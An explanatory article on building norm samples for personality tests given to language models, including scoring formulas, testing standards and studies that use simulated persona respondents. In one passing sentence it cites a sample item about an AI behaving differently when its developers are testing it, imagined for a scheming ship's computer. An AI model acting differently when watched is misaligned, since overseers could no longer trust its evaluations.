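# Simulated Respondents as Norm Samples for AI Personality Tests

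## What is a norm sample, and why do AI personality tests need one?

A norm sample is the group whose scores on a psychological test serve as the comparison for everyone else who takes it. Psychologists need one because a personality score means little on its own. In recent years, researchers have given personality questionnaires to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but no agreed norm sample exists for these models. One proposal is to simulate one by prompting a language model to answer the test as many different people or characters, then using the spread of those answers as the norm.

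Suppose a chatbot completes a questionnaire on agreeableness, the tendency to be kind, trusting and cooperative, and averages 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot is unusually agreeable, even though its score is above the midpoint of 3. If most people describe themselves as fairly kind, 4.2 may be an ordinary score for a person. It may be a low score for a chatbot, because developers train chatbots to be helpful and polite.

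### From answers to scores

Personality questionnaires consist of items, usually short statements that the respondent rates. *SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) presented chatbots with statements such as "You know how to comfort others" and offered five options, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". On a forward-keyed item, agreement indicates more of the trait, so "Very Accurate" earns 5 points and "Very Inaccurate" earns 1. On a reverse-keyed item, such as "You take little interest in other people" on a scale of warmth, agreement indicates less of the trait, so the item score is 6 minus the points the same answer would earn on a forward-keyed item. The raw score for a trait is the sum or, as in *SAC*, the mean of the item scores.

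Test makers mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items to limit response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the answer scale regardless of an item's content. On a scale with five items of each kind, a respondent who always marks "Very Accurate" scores 5 on each forward-keyed item and 1 on each reverse-keyed item. The mean is 3, so the habit of agreeing is not mistaken for a strong trait.

A raw score becomes a norm-referenced score when it states a position relative to a norm sample. Timmerman, Voncken and Albers, in *A Tutorial on Regression-Based Norming of Psychological Tests With GAMLSS*, describe this position in the reference population as what makes a proper interpretation of the score possible. The simplest version is the z-score:

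z = (X − M) / SD

Here X is the raw score, M is the norm sample's mean, and SD is the sample's standard deviation, which measures how far its members' scores typically are from the mean. Many personality tests convert z to a T-score, T = 50 + 10z, which avoids negative numbers and decimals for most respondents. A T-score of 50 is the norm sample's average, and every 10 points equal one standard deviation.

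The chatbot's score of 4.2 gives z = (4.2 − 3.7) / 0.6 = 0.83 and T = 58 against an invented norm sample of people with a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If the scores follow a normal curve, this puts the chatbot at about the 80th percentile. The same score gives z = −0.8, T = 42 and a place near the 21st percentile against an invented norm sample of chatbots with a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The result depends on the spread of the norm sample as well as its mean. If the standard deviation among people were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same score and the same human mean would give z = 1.67 and T = 67.

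A researcher can also find percentiles by counting respondents directly, without assuming a normal curve. The university course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores* give a formula for this: take the number of respondents at or below a score, subtract half of those exactly at it, and divide by the sample size. In the notes' example, 38 of 52 people score 31 or lower and three of them score exactly 31, so the percentile rank of 31 is (38 − 1.5) / 52, or 70%. Direct counting is safer when many respondents score near the top of the scale, because the normal curve then gives the wrong percentile for a given z.

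### What test makers require of a norm sample

These formulas work with any list of numbers, but whether the result deserves attention depends on where the numbers came from. The main American rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). Under Standard 5.8, norms should refer to clearly described populations, including the groups with whom test users will ordinarily want to compare their test takers. Under Standard 5.9, a report on norms should specify the population, the sampling procedure, the participation rate, any weighting, the dates of testing and the precision of the norms.

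The European counterpart, the *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025) from the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations, has numerical thresholds. It guides expert reviewers who rate published tests from 0 to 4. A norm sample counts as representative if it resembles the intended population in characteristics such as age, gender, education and ethnicity, and if it was tested for a similar purpose and under similar conditions. The federation prefers random sampling. The test maker may give members of an under-represented subgroup more weight, up to double.

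EFPA regards fewer than 200 respondents as too few for most purposes and asks for at least 300 for high-stakes decisions, because of sampling error. With 200 respondents, the standard error of the mean is 1/√200, or 0.071 standard deviations, which is about 0.7 of a T-score point. That is tolerable in the middle of the distribution. But very few of the 200 respondents have extreme scores, so the norm is much less accurate at the high and low ends, where the important decisions often fall.

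Norms also go out of date. EFPA rates norms less than ten years old as excellent and norms 20 or more years old as inadequate. The American standards make the publisher responsible for renewing norms often enough to keep interpretations accurate. Norms of any age can become inadequate if the items or instructions change, or if later respondents take the test under very different conditions from the norm sample.

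A large human norm sample can still provide norms for specific groups. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) uses 18,591 people's answers to a 300-item questionnaire and provides separate tables for different age groups. A 16-year-old and a 40-year-old with the same raw score can therefore receive different T-scores.

Some psychologists object to published norms. The questionnaire behind those tables comes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection that also supplied the items for *SAC*. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* offers no norms and calls most of them misleading, because it is hard to find a population that one's own respondents represent. It recommends local norms instead, so a teacher who tests a class would compare each student with the mean and standard deviation of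 that class. This advice is sensible for students, who plainly belong to their class, but someone testing a chatbot would still have to decide which group to compare it with.

### Reliability and validity are separate matters

Norms are easy to confuse with reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores, or the degree to which they are free of random measurement error. A reliable test gives similar results when the same respondent takes it twice or takes two equivalent versions. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting the scores as measures of the intended trait. For a test of agreeableness, such evidence might be that high scorers behave more cooperatively.

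A personality questionnaire can give reliable results for language models while its validity remains in doubt. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared 44-item and 10-item versions of the same questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) across eight models. The two versions agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The study also derived trait profiles from the responses the models were likely to generate in described scenarios. These profiles correlated at only 0.26 with the long questionnaire and 0.11 with the short one. Under an alternative way of scoring the generated responses, both correlations were below 0.2.

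In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, five times each in Chinese and in English. Here too, the answers were so repeatable that a statistical classifier could identify the model from its item responses in more than 80% of cases, compared with 11% by guessing. Yet Shao and colleagues call the validity of such questionnaires for artificial systems provisional.

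A norm sample does not make a questionnaire reliable or valid. If a questionnaire meant to measure agreeableness instead measures a model's habit of choosing polite answers, a norm sample of 100,000 respondents will show precisely how the model compares on politeness, but the result will be labeled agreeableness. A reliable and valid questionnaire still needs norms, because without them it can rank two chatbots but cannot show whether either is unusual.

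### Who answers when a language model takes a test

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Because those documents contain the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters, the model can continue a text in any of their voices. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to produce the words of one character, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as the source of the identity that chat models adopt by default. The default assistant is the character that a chat model presents when nobody has assigned it another.

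A persona prompt is a few sentences instructing a model to answer as a described person or character, for example a retired nurse who dislikes crowds. Lu and colleagues prepared persona prompts for 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. A simulated respondent is one persona prompt together with the test answers the model gives under it, and a simulated norm is a norm sample made of simulated respondents.

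Questionnaires for AI systems are usually meant to measure the default assistant. Shao and colleagues, for instance, told each model to answer as the current AI model, based on its usual tendencies, and not to role-play. The score therefore describes one character the model can produce, under one set of instructions.

### Reading scores without a norm

In *SAC*, for example, Chittem and colleagues interpreted such scores without a norm sample. They gave 163 items covering 16 traits to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three models averaged 4.60, 4.90 and 4.70 on warmth, and 1.50, 1.10 and 1.60 on emotionality. The researchers note that human averages on personality inventories tend to lie near the midpoint of 3, with variances (squared standard deviations) between 0.8 and 1.2. They acknowledge that they used no specific norm dataset, but conclude that the models' results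 are similar to the human ones and that this is further proof of human-like behaviour.

The comparison does not support that conclusion. Warmth scores of 4.6 to 4.9 are not near 3, and Gemini's average of 5.00 on emotional stability is as far from 3 as the scale allows. The midpoint is also a poor substitute for a human average because it depends only on the answer scale, while a human average depends on the trait, the wording of the items and the people who answered.

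The variances in *SAC* describe how much one model's answers differ from item to item within a trait, whereas the standard deviation in a z-score describes how much respondents differ from one another. *SAC* treats its variances as a sign of internal consistency. GPT-4o's item variance on warmth was 0.80, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.89. Computing (4.60 − 3) / 0.89 gives 1.8, but this isn't GPT-4o's position in any group, because the calculation uses no data from a group of respondents.

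Results from a second questionnaire in the same paper show that a raw score means little by itself. Its items were about how often, how deeply or how willingly the models do certain things, again with answers from 1 to 5. Claude's score for distrust was 1.50 on the original items and 3.80 on the new ones, while GPT-4o's was 2.50 and 4.00. Some of this difference may come from a fault in one of the questionnaires, which would be a problem of validity. But even two sound questionnaires can have different typical scores, and each then needs its own norm.

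### Three possible reference groups

People are the obvious comparison group for a chatbot, and large datasets of their responses already exist. Shao and colleagues scored their models against 603,322 people, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) took its population values from more than 130,000 internet respondents. The resulting score is easy to interpret, for example "more agreeable than 80% of the people who took this test". The objection is that a chatbot does not belong to the population that test makers used for calibration. *Position* (2025), which opposes using human tests on AI systems, argues that the score then loses its intended meaning, since nobody has shown that the items relate to the same trait in a machine.

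Some items hardly apply to a chatbot. When Shao and colleagues allowed "not applicable" as an answer, about 13% of items, and 27% of emotional stability items, still had no usable rating after up to five attempts.

A sample of many different models avoids comparing machines with humans, and *MindShift* (2025) computes its T-scores from a population of language models for this reason. Nine models are a reasonable number for a study but far fewer than 200 respondents, and they are not independent draws. In the results of Shao and colleagues, two Claude models had nearly overlapping profiles. New versions also appear every few months, so a norm of this kind would go out of date much faster than a human one.

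The remaining candidate is a set of personas played by a language model. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages of simulated respondents for psychological research in general: they are cheaper and faster to use than human participants, and the researcher can vary one characteristic while holding the others constant. They have two further advantages as a norm sample. Their number has no practical limit, so a researcher can reach 1,000 respondents, the size that EFPA rates as excellent, by writing more prompts. They can also answer items written only for AI systems. No human norm can exist for a statement such as "I behave the same way whether or not my developers are testing me", but a model can rate it in the role of a loyal household robot or a scheming ship's computer.

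Li and colleagues nevertheless regard such simulations as tools for generating hypotheses and exploring populations, not as substitutes for studies of real individuals. Using them as a norm sample is more demanding, because every later score depends on the sample's mean and spread. If ten thousand simulated respondents could be treated as independent draws from a population, the standard error of their mean would be only 0.01 standard deviations, but it would still be unclear which population they represented.

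## How is a simulated norm sample built?

To build a simulated norm sample, a researcher chooses a target population, obtains personas to stand for its members, writes a prompt that combines each persona with the test, collects the model's answers, scores them, and computes a mean and a standard deviation for each scale. The last two steps are the same as for human respondents. The earlier steps involve choices that do not arise with human respondents and that can change the T-scores considerably.

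### Population and personas

Researchers select a human norm sample from people who already exist. Shao and colleagues, for example, started with 1,015,341 records from an online 50-item questionnaire. They kept the records that were the only submission from their internet address and had a valid answer to every item, which left a norm sample of 603,322 people. These volunteers may not represent humanity. Simulated respondents are created by writing personas, so the method of writing them determines the population.

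*Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes a persona as a written profile, a vector (a list of numbers) or an interview transcript, prepared before the simulation starts. Personality studies mostly use written profiles.

Crowdworkers invented some of these profiles. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to create characters for PersonaChat, a dataset meant to make chatbots better at small talk. Each worker saw one example and wrote five sentences of at most 15 words each. One character loves the beach, has a father with a car dealership and is on a diet. The researchers told workers not to use personal information, so the 1,155 characters represent, at most, who online workers thought would make good conversation, rather than the workers themselves or any other real population. Many profiles also reveal little about temperament, so the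 model has to infer how anxious or orderly someone is from their job, pets and favourite food.

A researcher can tie the sample more closely to a real population by drawing each persona's age, sex, education and ethnicity in census proportions. The sample can then represent a country's adults, at least in those characteristics. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, used a statistical model of demographic data to create a roster of simulated police officers. They describe the roster as balanced, which helps in comparing groups, but a norm for police officers would need to match each group's actual share of the force. Even correct shares do not guarantee a correct spread of personality, because people with the same demographics differ widely. *Personas Are Not People* argues that a fixed persona, however detailed, cannot reproduce what is specific to a person beyond their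 group's typical response.

Records of real respondents contain some of this individual information. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) uses a national panel of 2,058 people who had completed a battery of psychological questionnaires. Each persona consists of one person's verbatim answers to every item of one questionnaire, not a summary trait score. The model then completes a different questionnaire as that person. The study does this with 40 people for each pair of questionnaires. Because these people had answered both, a researcher can check the simulated answers against the real ones.

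Longer records do not necessarily help much. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) generated personas from answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Using 80% of the survey questions to write the personas, instead of 20%, reduced the average distance between the simulated and real answer distributions only from 0.184 to 0.163, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

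*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) distinguishes reproducing the answers of specific individuals from reproducing the distribution of answers in a population. A norm requires only the second, because its mean and standard deviation depend only on the distribution. Among the available sources, records from a representative panel have the best claim to represent real people. But a researcher who has such a panel can often obtain a human norm directly, so simulation is mainly useful when the panel members have not answered the new test. Their records are also of little use for items that apply only to AI systems.

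Language models can also write the biographies themselves, but the result depends heavily on which traits the researcher specifies. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models write personas to match given scores on a short Eysenck questionnaire, which measures extraversion and neuroticism but not agreeableness or conscientiousness. The personas then took the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's personas varied widely in extraversion, which had been specified (mean 2.81, standard deviation 1.49), but nearly all scored high on agreeableness, which had not (mean 4.56, standard deviation 0.23).

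The invented chatbot with an agreeableness score of 4.2 would receive a T-score of 34 against these personas. Against GPT-3.5's personas, which had a mean of 4.27 and a standard deviation of 0.27, it would receive a 47. Such personas represent people as one particular model simulates them.

Finally, a researcher can use archetypes, such as the 275 roles of Lu and colleagues. Yost and colleagues assigned each officer one of eight types, including the "Tough Cop", the "Reciprocator", the lazy "Avoider" and the unconfident "Avoider". GPT-4.1 then wrote a biography that combined the archetype with the demographic details and the setting of a police memoir.

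Archetypes are a reasonable choice if the target population is the range of characters a model can play. That range may be the most relevant comparison for a test written only for AI systems. But no census of characters exists. If the list contains more villains, the norm's average honesty will probably fall, and every chatbot will look more honest by comparison.

A model can also answer without a persona. Di Cursi and colleagues gave a model no text about the person so that they could recover the distribution of traits it had implicitly learned in training, which they then compared with a human distribution. This is a useful baseline for checking whether personas add anything, but it is a poor norm sample because the respondents differ only through random variation in the output.

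### Prompt, administration and scoring

A typical prompt contains a persona, an instruction to answer as that persona, a test item and the answer options. Small changes in format can alter the answers. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, reversed the order of the answer options on the Big Five Inventory, agreement between the original and reversed versions was 0.401 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

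Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced the answer options with open questions and had an AI rater score the replies. They also moved the persona into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, to limit the effect of how individual requests were worded. Open questions eliminate the problem of option order, but the norm then depends on the rater's judgement as well as on the respondents.

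EFPA requires similar testing conditions, so the chatbot being scored should get the same items, options and instructions as the simulated respondents, with only the persona removed. Otherwise, its T-score will partly reflect the difference in format.

The researcher must also decide whether to present all items in one conversation or each item in a new one. In a single conversation, the model can make later answers agree with earlier ones, so the respondent may appear more consistent than the persona alone would make it. Using a new conversation for each item removes this influence and any effect of item order, but it is more expensive, because 1,000 respondents and 300 items require 300,000 requests, each with the persona repeated.

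There are several ways to turn the model's output into an answer. Suppose that a prompt leads the model to assign probabilities of 20%, 55% and 25% to the answers 3, 4 and 5:

- Taking the most likely answer always gives 4.
- Sampling gives 3, 4 or 5 at random in those proportions.
- Weighting each answer by its probability gives 4.05.

If 1,000 different personas all led to these same probabilities, the item's standard deviation would be 0 under the first and third methods and 0.67 under sampling. The 0.67 would be random noise, since the personas didn't affect the probabilities. The average of ten such items, sampled independently, would still have a standard deviation of 0.21. A norm can therefore have a plausible spread even if its respondents don't really differ, and it can lose small differences if the model always gives its most likely answer.

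### 1,250 response profiles per model

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues produced one of the largest sets of simulated test answers for *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They wanted to find out whether personality tests give reliable and valid results for language models, and they did not set norms. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

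The researchers needed variation because the usual statistics for reliability and validity cannot be computed from a single respondent. One of them, Cronbach's alpha, measures how well the items of a scale go together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σs²ᵢ / s²ₜ)

Here k is the number of items, s²ᵢ is the variance of item i across respondents, and s²ₜ is the variance of the total score. When items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. If a model gives only one set of answers, all the variances are zero and alpha is undefined.

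Serapio-García and colleagues combined each of 50 short self-descriptions from PersonaChat with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, such as numbers from 1 to 5 or letters from A to E. This gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 response profiles. Each of the 18 models answered 419 items under every profile, giving 523,750 answers per model. The items made up a 300-item Big Five questionnaire (the IPIP-NEO), the Big Five Inventory, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

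The researchers presented each item to the model separately. For Google's PaLM models, they chose the possible answer with the highest probability. For the other models, they used software that restricted the output to the permitted answers.

The results depended strongly on training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, mostly gave inconsistent answers. PaLM 62B's alphas, for example, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. After Google trained the same model to follow instructions, its average reliabilities were in the mid to high 0.90s.

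Validity followed a similar pattern. The researchers checked whether scores for the same trait correlated across the two Big Five questionnaires, and whether these correlations were clearly stronger than those between different traits. For GPT-4o, same-trait correlations averaged 0.90 and exceeded those between different traits by 0.48, above the researchers' threshold of 0.40. GPT-3.5 Turbo's same-trait correlation was also high, at 0.84, but the margin was only 0.28, so its scales separated the traits less well. For the Llama 2 base models, scores for the same trait were practically uncorrelated.

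A mean and standard deviation computed from the 1,250 profiles would be a misleading norm, because the profiles cover only 50 different characters, each appearing 25 times with different wording. If the wording had no effect, the sample would contain 50 respondents copied 25 times. The standard error of its mean would be 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations, instead of the 0.03 that 1,250 independent respondents would give. If the wording did have an effect, the standard deviation would combine differences between characters with the model's sensitivity to phrasing. Human norm samples don't include this kind of variation because everyone reads the same instructions.

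In another experiment in the same paper, Serapio-García and colleagues set each trait at one of nine levels by adding adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" to the self-descriptions, with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. A researcher can therefore use such prompts to place simulated respondents almost anywhere on the scale, and so choose the mean and spread of the norm.

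### T-scores from 41 models

*MindShift* used simulated respondents to set norms. It is based on the MMPI-2, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. The study selected 15 scales for problems such as anxiety, depression and cynicism, and three validity scales designed to detect careless or overly flattering answers.

The simulated respondents were 100 characters from PersonaChat. The prompt presented each character as a self-description, quoted a test statement, and had the model complete a sentence about whether the answer was true or false. This format also works with base models, which continue text but do not reliably follow instructions. Each statement had a fresh context, and the model always gave its most likely answer.

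Each character took the test once with its plain description and then 45 more times, each time with a different trait statement added. Each of the 15 scales had three statements. The negative one described the opposite of the problem, the weak one a mild form and the strong one a severe form. For depression, the negative statement included always being in a good mood, and the strong one included persistent guilt and suicidal thoughts.

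In tests with Qwen-2 and Llama-3, the large instruction-tuned models' scores moved in the expected direction in 98% to 100% of cases with strong statements and in 95% to 97% with negative ones. *MindShift* treats this as evidence that the scales are valid, but the evidence is weak because the statements describe the same symptoms as the test items, so a model can pass by matching the two texts.

For the norm, *MindShift* pooled the answers of 41 models, with and without the added statements, and computed a mean and standard deviation for each scale. It then reported T-scores for the models in their plain roles, including these:

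| Model | Anxiety | Depression | Anger | Cynicism | Defensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, base | 61 | 63 | 60 | 62 | 39 |
| Gemma-2 9B, instruction-tuned | 45 | 45 | 42 | 41 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 53 | 58 | 59 | 62 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 44 | 44 | 45 | 50 | 52 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 36 | 37 | 39 | 39 | 58 |

Each T-score in *MindShift* is an average over 100 invented characters, and the paper never scored the default assistant. A depression score of 63 for Gemma-2 means that the model plays characters such as vegetarians, skiers and car dealers' daughters as relatively gloomy. The scores therefore don't show that base models are anxious and depressed, or that instruction tuning makes them calm but defensive.

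The added statements also help determine the mean and spread. Two of the three versions for each scale describe the problem itself, which probably raises the mean. A higher mean may partly explain why most instruction-tuned models score in the low or middle 40s on anxiety and depression when they play the plain characters.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose plain characters endorse 20% of the anxiety items on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A chatbot that endorses 30% has a T-score of 60. Now add an equal number of anxious characters with a mean of 60% and the same standard deviation. The combined mean is 40%. The combined variance is the variance within each group plus the squared distance of the group means from the combined mean, or 10² + 20² = 500, so the standard deviation is 22.4. The chatbot's T-score falls to 45.5 although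 its answers have not changed. In *MindShift* the effect on a given scale should be smaller, because only three of the 45 statements target that scale directly, though some statements also touch on other scales. For instance, the strong anxiety statement also mentions low self-esteem, which has its own scale.

The size of the norm sample is also unclear. *MindShift* reports 135,000 answers in total, but 41 models, 100 characters and 46 versions of each character would give 188,600 completed tests. The reported figure equals 30 models times the 4,500 characters with added statements, and the paper does not explain the difference.

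It is also unclear whether the norm includes a model with invalid answers. *MindShift* excluded the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B for clear response bias because it answered "true" 96% of the time, yet the model still appears in the results with a T-score of 59 on depression. Readers therefore cannot tell exactly which respondents determined the mean and standard deviation. The American testing standards expect a report on norms to provide this information.

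### An unprompted model scored against personas

*MindShift* pools many models, whereas a single-model norm has one model play all the respondents. No published study appears to have built a single-model norm to score a default assistant. The closest case is a side result from Yost and colleagues, who studied how police personas change a model's behaviour. They compared the simulated officers' scores with those of the same model without a persona. Most of the paper's results come from Gemma-3-4b-Instruct, a small Google model.

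The respondents took two tests of the six HEXACO traits, which are similar to the Big Five with honesty-humility added. One was an ordinary questionnaire, and the other described police scenarios, each with six possible actions, one for each trait. The score for a trait was the share of scenarios in which the respondent chose that trait's action.

Yost and colleagues calculated z-scores by subtracting the unprompted model's score from the persona mean, because they were interested in the effect of the personas. Reversing the sign turns their figures into norm-referenced scores for the unprompted model, shown here as T-scores:

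| Trait | Questionnaire | Police scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 55 | 69 |
| Emotionality | 55 | 48 |
| Extraversion | 49 | 52 |
| Agreeableness | 50 | 44 |
| Conscientiousness | 38 | 51 |
| Openness | 62 | 40 |

Compared with the same kind of simulated police officers, the unprompted model scores unusually high on openness in the questionnaire but unusually low in the scenarios. Part of this disagreement may come from how the scenarios are scored, because choosing one trait's action more often means choosing the others less often. The unprompted model chose the action for openness in only 1.4% of scenarios, against 5.2% for the officers, so a small difference in behaviour produced a difference of 10 T-score points. The comparison group is also narrow. A questionnaire T-score of 38 on conscientiousness means that the model describes itself as less conscientious than the officers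 it plays, and a sample of artists or teenagers could give a quite different result.

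## Do persona prompts reproduce how real people answer?

Respondents simulated with persona prompts often roughly match a population's average answers, and they usually get the direction of the relationship between two traits right. They are less reliable at reproducing the full range of answers, which matters most for a norm, and they are poor at predicting how a particular person will answer.

### Algorithmic fidelity and its four criteria

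Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which a model given a person's background reproduces how people with that background answer. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Argyle and colleagues (2023). Their original definition requires the links between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in the model to mirror those in many different human groups. They reasoned that a model trained on the writing of many groups has many biases rather than one, and that a suitable prompt can select a particular group's bias.

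This suggests a way to correct for the fact that the people who write on the internet are not a representative population. Let B be a person's background and A an answer to a question. The share of a population that gives this answer is

P(A) = Σ P(A | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. Researchers can take P(B), the frequency of each background, from a representative survey. They then need the model only for P(A | B), the probability of the answer given the background. Argyle and colleagues called this method silicon sampling and proposed four criteria for judging whether a model is good enough for it:

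- Social science Turing test: readers cannot distinguish the model's responses from human ones.
- Backward continuity: readers can infer key parts of the persona's background from the responses.
- Forward continuity: the responses follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- Pattern correspondence: the responses show the same relationships between ideas, backgrounds and behaviour as human data.

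They set no numerical thresholds and recommended looking for repeated support across topics, measures and groups.

"Out of One, Many" tested GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, by giving it first-person backstories built from the records of real American survey respondents. In one study, people and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans, and 2,873 evaluators judged the lists. The evaluators believed a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance.

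In another study, GPT-3 predicted how respondents had voted in three presidential elections. Its average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1% in 2012, when the real share was 40.4%, 43.2% in 2016, when it was 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, when it was 41.2%. Predicted and actual votes had a correlation of between 0.90 and 0.94, on a version of the measure designed for two-way choices. A last study gave GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's survey answers and asked for the twelfth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of association between pairs of answers differed from the human value by 0.026 on average.

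These results made the method popular, but votes are easy to predict. The backstories included party identification and ideology, which strongly predict how most Americans vote, and GPT-3 did worst on independents, whose votes can't be predicted from party. Few persona prompts include information as closely tied to a person's agreeableness as party identification is to their vote.

### Averages, distributions and individuals

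A simulated sample can match a population's average, its whole distribution of scores, or the scores of particular people, but matching one does not guarantee matching the others. Suppose four people score 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a trait, and a researcher simulates each person. The table shows three possible results and the T-score a chatbot scoring 4 would get against each sample.

| Sample | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with the real scores | Chatbot's T-score |
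|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 1.12 | – | 54 |
| Everyone alike | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Right order, too close together | 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 1 | 72 |
| Right scores, wrong people | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3.5 | 1.12 | −1 | 54 |

A norm needs only the distribution, so a simulation can get every person wrong and still give the correct T-score, as one of these three does. Another ranks the people perfectly but gives a badly wrong T-score, even though all three have the right average.

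The distribution in question is that of the scale scores. Matching the answers to each item is not enough, because the spread of a scale score also depends on how strongly the items go together. If k items each have standard deviation s and correlate with one another at r on average, the variance of their mean is

s² / k × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Consider a scale score that is the mean of ten items, where each item has a standard deviation (s) of 1 and the average correlation between items (r) is 0.3. The standard deviation of the scale score is then 0.61. If simulated respondents match the distribution of answers to each item perfectly, but their answers to different items are uncorrelated (r = 0), it falls to 0.32. A chatbot one point above the mean would then have a T-score of 82 instead of 66.

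Current models have trouble combining answers the way people do. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared complete sets of answers to 100 survey questions. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated respondent and to the nearest other real respondent, then divided the 95th percentile of the first distance by that of the second. A ratio of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would. On the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, six language models had ratios between 1.20 and 1.28 for American respondents. A simple program that drew each answer independently from the human distribution, ignoring correlations between questions, did better, at 1.16. A statistical model that also used those correlations reached 1.04.

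A norm for a single trait can be reliable despite some of these failures, because different combinations of answers can add up to the same score. But the same failures make a norm for personality profiles unreliable, because it depends on how traits occur together. For example, a researcher needs to know how often high warmth and low honesty occur together to say that a chatbot's combination of the two is rare.

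### How close current models come

The average is the easiest of these targets to reproduce, but simulated averages can still have errors that test makers would consider large. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated real Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the simulated and human answers on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. The simulated averages differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations of the human answers.

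An error of that size in a norm's mean would shift every T-score by 3.5 points, five times the standard error from sampling 200 people. Peng and colleagues note that a sample of about ten people would estimate the average roughly as accurately as the simulated respondents do. Adding more simulated respondents would not reduce the error, because it comes from the model.

The correlation between people's answers and their simulated counterparts' answers averaged only 0.20. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) suggest why simulations can reproduce averages tolerably well but individual answers badly. They built 14,000 personas from respondents in 28 European countries and asked two models 15 attitude questions. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for someone with the persona's background, but at only 0.28 and 0.26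 with the actual person's answer. Real people's answers correlated with the typical answer at 0.44.

The models gave more typical answers than real people do. Individual departures from the typical answer largely cancel out in a group average, so leaving them out does little harm there. But they add to the spread of a distribution, so a sample without them has too little spread.

### Why a high hit rate can mislead

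Many studies report how often a simulated respondent gives the same answer as the matching person. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, used this measure to test whether personas help. They took 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and described each respondent by eight characteristics, including age, education, religion and occupation. Two models answered the questions with this description in the prompt and again with only the description removed.

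| | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would match 27.3% of the answers. The personas made no statistically significant difference overall. They had little effect on most questions and large effects on a few. The largest shifts tended to occur in groups with few respondents, which would be a problem for a norm with separate tables for different groups. Both models tested are small and far behind the frontier, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

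The hit rate is also a poor way to judge a norm, because a model can do well by always giving the most popular answer. The revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 1,052 Americans. Personas with only demographic information matched 60.4% of people's answers to the General Social Survey. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question matched 59.3%, but a sample like that has no spread, so it could not produce T-scores.

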